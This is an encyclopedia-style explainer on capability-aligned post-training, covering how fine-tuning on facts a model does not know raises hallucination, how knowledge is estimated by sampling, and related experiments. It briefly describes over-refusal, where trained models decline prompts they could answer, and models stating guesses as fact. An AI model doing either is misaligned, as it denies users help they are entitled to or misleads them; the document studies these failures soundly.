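# Capability-aligned post-training: training language models on data matched to what they can reliably generate

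## What post-training is, and what it means to match it to a model's abilities

Capability-aligned post-training is a way of preparing the answers used to train a language model to respond to people. Ordinarily, a developer trains the model to reproduce correct answers from a dataset, whether or not the model has the knowledge or skill to come up with them. In capability-aligned post-training, the developer first tests what the model can get right on its own. The developer then keeps whatever the model can generate correctly in the training answers, and deletes the rest, marks it as uncertain, or replaces it with an admission of ignorance. Developers hope the model will make fewer false statements as a result, but some of its answers also get shorter or disappear.

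### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that a base model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark about how important the question is. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

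Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer pairs each prompt with a target, the response the model should reproduce, and continues next-token training on these pairs. In ordinary SFT, the target is the reference answer, the correct response that came with the dataset. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and a person or program scores them.

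To build capability-aligned data, a developer has to get answers from the base model before any post-training. The main method is few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples before the new question so that an answer in the same format becomes the natural continuation. The developer also uses sampling. At each step the model assigns a score z to every possible token. The software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, then draws a token at random using those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the top-scoring tokens, and T = 0 by convention means always taking the top one, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the same question can produce a different answer each time.

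Even with greedy decoding, a base model's answer can change with the examples in the prompt, so one answer is a poor guide to what the model can do. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked one of Google's base models for the capital of Toledo District. It answered Belmopan with some sets of examples and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, with others.

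### Missing facts, lost facts and false beliefs

Here, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include content that is internally inconsistent or lacks factual support. The narrower sense is close to "factuality hallucinations", which *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) defines as claims that contradict real-world facts. The definition includes "presented as fact" because a wrong date that the model flags as a guess does little to mislead readers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) likewise describes hallucination as guessing when the model could have admitted uncertainty.

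The obvious cause is that the model lacks the fact, perhaps because the pre-training text never contained it. But a model can also have a fact and fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig there. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Models are often trained on Wikipedia, so they probably encode a smaller share of more obscure facts.

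A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model get a fact wrong that it otherwise gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a neutral prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be factual and precise. They also tried correcting such errors by adding an instruction to answer accurately. This restored the right answer in 9 to 51 per cent of cases where the model had produced it before, depending on the model and the setting, but in fewer than 4 per cent of cases where it never had. A developer who treats every error as ignorance will therefore discard facts that the model could have produced with a different prompt or better training.

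A false belief is harder to catch because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it might if the pre-training text repeated a popular mistake. Becker and colleagues warn that a base model's knowledge may contain such beliefs, so a claim can match that knowledge perfectly and still be wrong. More sampling does not distinguish these errors from facts the model reliably gets right, so someone has to check the claim against an outside source.

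### Five targets for one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Write a short biography of Edla Korvin", a little-known botanist invented for this example. The reference answer makes six claims: she was a botanist, was born in 1871, came from Turku, studied in Uppsala, published a catalogue of Baltic mosses, and died in 1940. The base model, given a few-shot prompt, writes that she was a botanist from Turku who published a catalogue of Baltic mosses and died in 1952, which is the wrong year. When the developer asks the model separate questions, it also reliably gives Uppsala, but it never gets either year right.

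If the developer trains on the reference answer, the model learns from four of the claims to connect the question to things it can already recall, which is what SFT is for. It can't already recall the two years. It may memorise them, which is harmless but only helps with questions about Korvin. Or it may learn the general pattern that a biography includes a birth year and a death year, and give both for the next obscure botanist even if it doesn't know them.

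The model's raw output avoids this because the base model produced all of it. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier method, FLAME, that uses such outputs for prompts that call for factual knowledge. But training now treats 1952 as correct, so the model practices stating a guess as fact.

A third possibility is to delete the false death year from the raw output, so that the model learns to write a shorter biography without the date. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar et al., 2026) builds its targets in roughly this way. The method needs an evaluator, a person, program or model that can tell which claims are true. The target also omits Uppsala, because the draft never mentioned it. Lucky guesses remain in the target, since the evaluator would have passed 1940 if the model had hit on it by chance.

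Or the developer can start from the reference answer and remove the two years that the model cannot recall. This keeps Uppsala and most of the original author's phrasing. If the reference is accurate, it also keeps out the model's false beliefs, because every remaining claim comes from the reference. But this option depends entirely on the recall test. The example assumes a perfect test, which makes the option look better than it is.

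The last target is a refusal, such as "I don't have reliable information about Edla Korvin". It contains no false claim, and it teaches abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or ability. But it leaves out four facts that the model could have given. Training on many such targets may make the model refuse whenever a name looks obscure. Refusing a prompt that the model could have answered correctly is called over-refusal.

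### Correctness and completeness

To compare such responses an evaluator splits them into fragments, the smallest parts that it judges separately. In a biography a fragment is one factual claim; in a mathematical solution it is one step, and in a program one line of code. Two ratios follow:

- correctness = correct fragments / fragments given
- completeness = correct fragments / fragments desired

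Machine-learning researchers call correctness precision and completeness recall. The model's raw output contains four fragments, three of them correct, and the reference has six, so the output's correctness is 3/4 = 0.75 and its completeness is 3/6 = 0.50. A common way to combine the two is their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

| Target | Claims it contains | Correctness | Completeness |
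|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | All six | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Raw output | Botanist, Turku, moss catalogue, death in 1952 (false) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Raw output without the false claim | Botanist, Turku, moss catalogue | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Reference without the unknown claims | Botanist, Turku, Uppsala, moss catalogue | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Refusal | None | 0/0, undefined | 0/6 = 0.00 |

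These scores measure only the quality of the target texts. The reference answer gets a perfect score, but a developer can't learn anything from that score about the model that results from training on it.

A refusal is neither correct nor incorrect, so every evaluation needs a convention for scoring it. One measure that Becker and colleagues report counts a refusal as fully supported by the evidence, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

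The number of "desired" fragments also needs a definition. The preprint of *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) uses two. The first, n_all, is the number of fragments in a full answer, which is six for Korvin. The second, n_capable, is the number of correct fragments in the base model's own few-shot response, which is three. With its false claim removed, the raw output has a completeness of 0.50 under n_all and 3/3, or 1.00, under n_capable. The trimmed reference would get 4/3 under n_capable, an odd result that arises because n_capable counts only the correct fragments in one response and misses whatever else the model could have recalled.

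Three correct claims out of four would be a high score for a biography of a little-known person. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* tests four open base models on biographies of people drawn at random from Wikipedia. The best, Llama-3-70B, got 30.9 per cent of its fragments right, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, got 6.3 per cent. On medical questions, the same two models got 83.8 and 60.8 per cent right. These models are old and fairly small, but the gap between subjects shows why a developer has to measure a model's limit separately for each kind of prompt.

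### Where the idea came from

The worry about mismatched answers predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao published a post called *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning is training by imitation of expert demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Gao pointed out that the demonstrator may know more than the model. If x is what the demonstrator does and h is the information that only the demonstrator has, a model that imitates without seeing h can at best match the overall distribution P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h), summed over all possible values of h. Sampling from that distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's own prior and then acting as though the model had observed that value. Korvin's biographer, for example, had looked up the year she died. A model that imitates the biographer well will draw a year from its own prior and state it in the same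 flat tone.

Gao thought this was especially bad because nothing in the output reveals it. The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a model knows more than its demonstrator and learns to imitate the demonstrator's ignorance.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. If the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars, a training example that asks for it teaches the model to answer correctly. If the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off, an example with the right answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know. Conversely, training on wrong answers can teach it to withhold information. Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs would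 hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers draw on a larger store of facts.

Goldberg wrote the argument out at length that April and narrowed its scope. He argued that supervised training on questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge "teaches the model to lie". The argument does not apply when the answer is in a text that the user supplies, or when the user wants fiction. He saw no way around the problem within SFT, because nobody knows what the model knows, so nobody can tell which reference answers are safe or where to write "I don't know". He concluded that developers had to use RL, where invented answers earn bad scores in the long run.

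Later researchers challenged the assumption that developers don't know what the model knows. If a developer can test the base model claim by claim, SFT can avoid the problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues call data "capability-aligned" when it encodes "what the model can and cannot reliably generate", and they apply the idea to mathematics and code as well as facts. Becker and colleagues use the term "knowledge-aligned" fine-tuning and don't cover skills.

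### Two premises

Capability-aligned post-training assumes that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If fine-tuning could easily add new ones, removing the hard parts of the targets would waste a chance to teach those abilities. This assumption is usually stated as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023), which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pre-training, while later training selects the format in which the model uses them. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

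In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" in the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, and how much shorter that program becomes when it can use the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance out of a pre-trained model. Getting the best performance could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for capability-aligned data, because the tests run on the base model. A skill that takes a lot of tuning to bring out may look absent in those tests, and the developer will cut it from the training data. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability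 Creation in Post-Training* (2026) goes further and allows that very good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

The other premise is that a model's computation contains usable signals of which facts it can reliably generate. A developer can sample the model repeatedly and find that Korvin's death year is a guess, but the trained model has to handle the next botanist a user asks about without that check. It can leave out only the years that would be guesses if something in its computation differs between those years and the ones it can reliably generate. Otherwise, it will learn to leave death years out of biographies generally, including Darwin's.

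There is decent evidence for such signals. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers they gave a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions were good and partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated there. A model that has learned when to stop in a biography may therefore still guess too freely about medicine.

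## What happens when training answers exceed what the model knows

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture that training a model on facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. Once the model had memorised many unknown answers, it began to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered before. Later experiments on other models produced the same result, but researchers disagree about the cause.

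### Sorting facts by how reliably the model recalls them

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact links a subject (Paris) to an object (France) through a relation (located in). The question leaves out the object ("Where is Paris located?"), and the model has to supply it from memory.

To label facts as known or unknown, Gekhman and colleagues defined P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M, at temperature T, gives the right answer a to question q under a random few-shot prompt. They estimated it with ten prompts per relation, each containing four solved examples. For each question and prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They used the share of correct answers among the 10 greedy ones to estimate P_Correct at T = 0, and the share among the 160 sampled ones to estimate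 it at T > 0. Labelling the whole dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model.

These two numbers sort every fact into one of four categories. The scheme's name is SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

| Category | Test | Example | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
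| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A fact counts as known if it falls into any category except Unknown. This test is lenient, because one correct answer in 160 samples is enough, and a model can correctly guess a common job such as "journalist" without knowing anything about the person. Guessing may partly explain why only 5 per cent of the training questions about which country a place is in were labelled Unknown, compared with 53 per cent of those about where a person was born. The Unknown label is more dependable. None of the fine-tuned models whose results Gekhman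 and colleagues broke down by category answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### Memorising unknown facts costs known ones

The main experiment used training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the share of Unknown facts varying from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no subjects or objects with the training set, so the model could answer them correctly only from what it had learned in pre-training.

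Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, and it fell further the longer training went on. But a set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the unknown examples might have been useless rather than harmful. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted them and trained on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference if training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, but it made a large difference after 50 epochs. Between those two points, the models trained on Unknown facts got much worse while those trained on the filtered sets hardly changed, so the unknown examples do harm, but only with long training.

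The delay occurs because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly. At the early stop it could already reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to the results after every epoch, across all the training sets. "Fitted" here means that the model reproduces the training answer, and each share is a fraction of the whole training set:

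accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known share) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown share)

For a training set that is half unknown to the model, the equation gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6 per cent when the model has fitted all of the known half and none of the unknown half. Once the model has fitted the unknown half too, accuracy drops by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, to 36.4 per cent. In the real half-unknown run, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the early stop to 38.8 at the end. The equation is about 2.4 points too low at both times, but it gets the size of the drop right. It explains 86 per cent of the variance, though many of the data points are successive epochs of the same run, so they aren't independent evidence.

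The harm also extended to kinds of questions that were absent from training. On seven held-out relations, the coefficients were smaller but had the same signs, at 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Memorising where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues thought this was because the model was learning a general habit of answering without grounds.

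They also kept the Unknown questions in the half-unknown set but replaced each answer with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions at the early stop and got 61.8 per cent of those right. After 50 epochs it answered slightly fewer, 55.6 per cent, and was still right on 61.8 per cent of them, so its accuracy no longer declined late in training. At the early stop, it therefore answered about 36 per cent of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent for the model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell from 57 per cent of all questions to about 22. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the relabelled model had clearly learned to decline some questions that it could have answered.

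The study's obvious weakness is that it used only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and tested on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. The smallest model's accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell to 78 per cent as the model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, memorised the Unknown facts. The two larger models ended at about 85 per cent, but stayed at 95 to 97 per cent when trained on known facts alone.

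These are large numbers of unknown facts, however, and ordinary instruction data contains fewer. Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses that includes facts only incidentally. Accuracy on facts the model had known rose from 82 per cent to 87 over the first three epochs, then fell to 79.5 by the fifth. The net loss was 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions.

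### The safest facts are not the best training data

One way to avoid any harm from unknown facts is to train only on the facts the model is surest of. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with equal-sized training sets, each drawn from a single SliCK category. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model got right at the early stop and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
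|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave about three points higher accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones. Nearly all of the gain came from the MaybeKnown questions, about a quarter of the test, where accuracy was almost ten points higher. The HighlyKnown questions left very little room for improvement, because every model got at least 95 per cent of them right at the early stop. A plausible explanation is that training a model on facts it recalls unreliably gives it practice at retrieving such facts. The natural mixture did just as well at the early stop, so a training set may only need to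 contain some MaybeKnown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues found that training Qwen 2.5-1.5B on HighlyKnown facts alone cut its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from 15 to 17 per cent down to 4 or 5 per cent. Training on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left it at about 14 per cent. They suggest that easy facts train the model in a kind of retrieval that doesn't work for weakly known ones. A developer building capability-aligned data can therefore set the threshold for "known" too strictly as well as too loosely. If the developer keeps only what the model gets right every time, the trained model may lose access to much of what it used to get right some of the time.

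### The best guess when the model can't recall the answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model gets a question whose answer it has never known, it falls back on the responses it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions.

The reason lies in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For SFT the loss on one example is −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model gives to the target y. When the model has useful associations with the prompt, it can lower the loss by giving the right answer a high probability. When it has none, the prompt might as well be blank, and the model has to use the same distribution P for all such prompts. Suppose there are n unfamiliar examples and n_y of them have the target y. The total loss is then

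L = −Σ n_y log P(y), summed over all targets y,

and the distribution that minimises it is P(y) = n_y / n. In other words, the best blind guess is to give each answer as often as it occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

Suppose the training data gives the birth years of a hundred botanists as obscure as Edla Korvin, and four of them were born in 1871. When asked for the birth year of another such botanist, about whom it knows nothing, the loss-minimising model gives 1871 a probability of 4 per cent and spreads the rest over the other birth years in the data. It never answers "I don't know", because none of the training examples has that answer and giving it any probability would raise the loss. If the developer relabels all hundred examples as "I don't know", the loss-minimising model gives that answer a probability of 1, and the loss on those examples falls to zero.

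A model can still do better by memorising each botanist's year, as PaLM 2-S eventually did. But it probably learns the blind guess first, because all hundred examples support that guess and only one gives any particular botanist's year. Leo Gao makes the same argument about imitating a better-informed demonstrator, and an experiment can test this version of it.

Kang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, by changing only the targets of the unfamiliar examples. They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four answers labelled A to D. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread. In another, the familiar questions kept the even spread, but the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions got less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards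 choosing each letter a quarter of the time, and the other moved towards an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues then turned to TriviaQA, where they counted a question as unfamiliar if more than half of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained on the correct answer to every question made more false statements as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that reply more often instead. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions regardless of familiarity, and the resulting model declined about equally often at every level of familiarity. To get selective abstention, a developer therefore has to put the refusals on the questions that this particular model can't answer.

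The same reasoning applies to RL, where the fallback is whatever earns the most reward on average over unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The trained model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, but abstained when it was 0. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, a guess has a higher expected reward only if it is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

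Developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score of each response, and it too can fall back on a default score when claims are unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI. Some of these responses contained true claims that Llama 2 could not verify, and the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims far too highly. They trained another on Llama 2's own responses, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it learned to give them lower scores. After RL with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, 53 per cent of the claims in Llama 2's biographies were true, compared with 64 per cent with the other reward model and 47 per cent with ordinary SFT.

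The argument about blind guesses is strongest when the model has learned nothing about the answer. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when the model has only partly learned it, as is typical for biography prompts.

### Do new facts disturb old ones?

A blind guess about an unknown botanist is one kind of hallucination, but a model can also give wrong answers to questions it could answer before training. Training PaLM 2-S only on Unknown facts reduced its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent, even though it had no need to guess at those. The habit of guessing may spread to these questions. Kaplan and colleagues think that the new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

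Three things could explain why training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on facts it already knew. If the model has learned to answer regardless of what it knows, the damage should be about the same for any set of unknown facts. If it is running out of storage, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old facts. If similar facts interfere with each other, facts about new subjects should do much more damage when those subjects resemble old ones.

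To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries some invented places are in. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points when the new places had name-like names, and by at most 4 when they had random identifiers. The drops were about the same when the researchers replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels: 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers.

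They also made intermediate names by swapping one or two tokens of the spliced names for random ones. Before training, they measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between the base model's representation of each type of name and its representations of real cities. Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
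|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Spliced names, two tokens swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced names, one token swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, its key, and the memory uses the key to score every possible answer. The answer with the highest score wins. Training on a new fact raises the score of the new answer for the new key, but keys overlap, so it also shifts the scores of old subjects:

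shift in an old subject's score = η × A × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, A depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap k_new · k_old. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also nudges Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are close. Over M new facts, the disturbance depends on S = M × (average ρ²). The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds that fact's margin m, the lead of the right answer over the runner-up. The chance of this rises with η√(S/d)/m, where d is the number of dimensions of the keys. Halving the overlap protects old facts as much as cutting the number of new ones to a quarter. The margin may also explain why the model forgot less secure facts first in the replication. Qwen 2.5-1.5B lost about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown ones.

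The formula is only a rough guide. If ρ were the similarity in the table, a million random identifiers would produce about 40 times the S of 10,000 spliced names and should do more damage, but they did less. Raw similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their model predicts the order of the effects.

The identifiers rule out a crude version of the guessing explanation, in which any unknown fact teaches the model to guess everywhere, but not Kang and colleagues' version, in which the response depends on how unfamiliar the question looks. A model could easily learn to guess for strings like Loc_fcfb46ee without ever guessing about Milan. The model's wrong answers about real cities might show whether it is guessing or facts are interfering. If it is guessing, the errors should follow the overall frequency of countries among the unfamiliar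 examples. If facts interfere, the errors should follow the countries of the invented places whose names are most like the city's.

A model can memorise unknown facts without much damage, which is better evidence for interference. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot, it learned nearly as many new facts but lost only about 2 points on old ones, instead of 15. The training targets were the same with and without the penalty. Interference is the simpler explanation for the difference, though it is possible that the targets taught a general habit of guessing and the penalty blocked that habit while still letting the model learn the facts.

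### When a whole kind of question is unknown

The invented places all appeared in one kind of question, whereas Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also varied the kind of question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They then further pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of them, so that they controlled which people it had learned about. They used half of the 2,000 for known training questions and the other half for the test, and the remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

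Dang and colleagues trained a model only on questions about known people, and it answered 54.9 per cent of the test questions about birth years correctly. When they replaced just the birth-year training questions with ones about unknown people, that figure fell to 25.2 per cent. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on death years and by about one point or less on universities and majors. The pattern was the same when they replaced the questions about each of the other three attributes instead. It also held for real facts from EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell by an average of 37 per cent on the affected kind of question and by about 3 per cent on the other kinds.

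Similar names can't explain this alone. The unknown people had the same sort of names in every question, yet nearly all the damage fell on the attribute whose training answers were unknown. Known examples seem to protect accuracy on the kind of question they belong to. In another test, Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the questions about one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually when they kept the remaining known questions, but dropped steeply when they deleted them and left only the few unknown ones. A developer who filters claims should therefore look at each kind of claim separately, since a handful of unknown death years may do more harm in a dataset with no known death years than in one with plenty.

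The blind guess is a good explanation for this. If every birth-year answer in the training data is unknown to the model, the person's name doesn't help predict the answer unless the model memorises each case, so it can do about as well by ignoring the name. Dang and colleagues found signs of this when they measured attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token as it produces the next one. Attention to the name fell as the share of unknown facts rose. They trained their models for only three passes through the data, whereas they describe 20 as enough to memorise most of the unknown facts. Much of the damage therefore probably came before the models had stored the new facts, which is hard to explain by interference from stored facts. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, the training data always included known examples of the same kind, and training ran until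 the model had memorised the new facts. Both mechanisms may well be real, and their relative importance may depend on the data and the length of training.

The attention result is a correlation, and a test of whether the link is causal gave mixed evidence. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers, the model made fewer errors on both the affected questions and real facts from EntityQuestions. But on the real facts, its attention to the names fell even further than without the penalty.

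The training also hurt accuracy more on questions with similar wording than on questions with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, and tested variants of each task. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7 per cent on paraphrases with the same meaning but mostly different words. If the model had learned to guess whenever it was asked about birth years, it should have done badly on the paraphrases too.

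Gekhman and colleagues left open whether the model had lost the old facts or just stopped recalling them. Dang and colleagues found some evidence that the facts were still there. They trained a model on unknown facts of all four kinds, then finished with a batch of known facts that made up 20 per cent of the data. Its accuracy on the test questions was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and well above that of a model trained on the same data in shuffled order. The final batch and the test covered different people, so the model can't have relearned the test answers from that batch.

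## Estimating what a model can reliably generate

All of these experiments began by sorting facts into known and unknown. Capability-aligned training requires the same sorting for every claim in its data. Researchers call the line between known and unknown facts the model's knowledge boundary. A developer can estimate it by checking whether sampled answers are correct, checking whether they agree with each other, prompting the model for a confidence estimate, reading its token probabilities, or training a classifier on its internal activations.

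### Counting correct answers

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and ten samples, that is 97 per cent. A developer who counts a fact as known if any sample is correct will therefore almost always label such a fact as known, although the model gets it wrong 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how often three rules would label a fact as known after ten samples.

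| How often the model is right | At least 1 of 10 correct | At least 6 of 10 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |

The most lenient rule also counts some lucky guesses as knowledge. If the model picks Edla Korvin's death year at random from 50 plausible years, it has an 18 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Across a thousand such biographies, the developer would label about 180 guessed years as known. Some questions are so easy to guess that even a strict rule fails. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* gives the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a model can get right about three-quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

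If the model gets a fact wrong ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. For a larger number of attempts n, all of them failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes 100 failures in a row to bring it down to 3 per cent. By the same calculation, ten correct answers out of ten only show that the true rate is above 74 per cent.

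These formulas assume independent samples, but answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If a developer draws m samples per prompt, and ρ is the correlation in correctness between two samples from one prompt, then n samples give about as precise an estimate as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. SliCK's 160 samples came from ten prompts, 16 from each. If ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 19 independent samples. For the same total number of samples, drawing one from each of many prompts therefore gives a more precise estimate than drawing many from one prompt.

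The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the correct answer is a single token with a probability of 40 per cent, and its only rival has 60 per cent. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the correct answer falls to 31 per cent. It therefore makes sense to test at the temperature at which the model will run.

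Calderon and colleagues took eight samples per question and required more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. They chose eight because that was enough to estimate the overall share of questions passing this test, across 2,150 facts, to within half a percentage point. But eight samples are too few to label individual facts reliably for a training set. A fact that the model recalls 60 per cent of the time will get fewer than five correct answers out of eight in 41 per cent of tests, and each of those failures would be a wrong label.

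Checking answers against the reference adds some error. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and a second model agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of answers. One disagreement was over whether "approximately 160 million" was correct when the reference answer was 159.2 million. Small error rates add up under a lenient rule that counts a fact as known if any sampled answer passes. With ten samples per fact, a grader that wrongly passes one answer in a hundred would label nearly 10 per cent of completely unknown facts as known, if its mistakes were independent.

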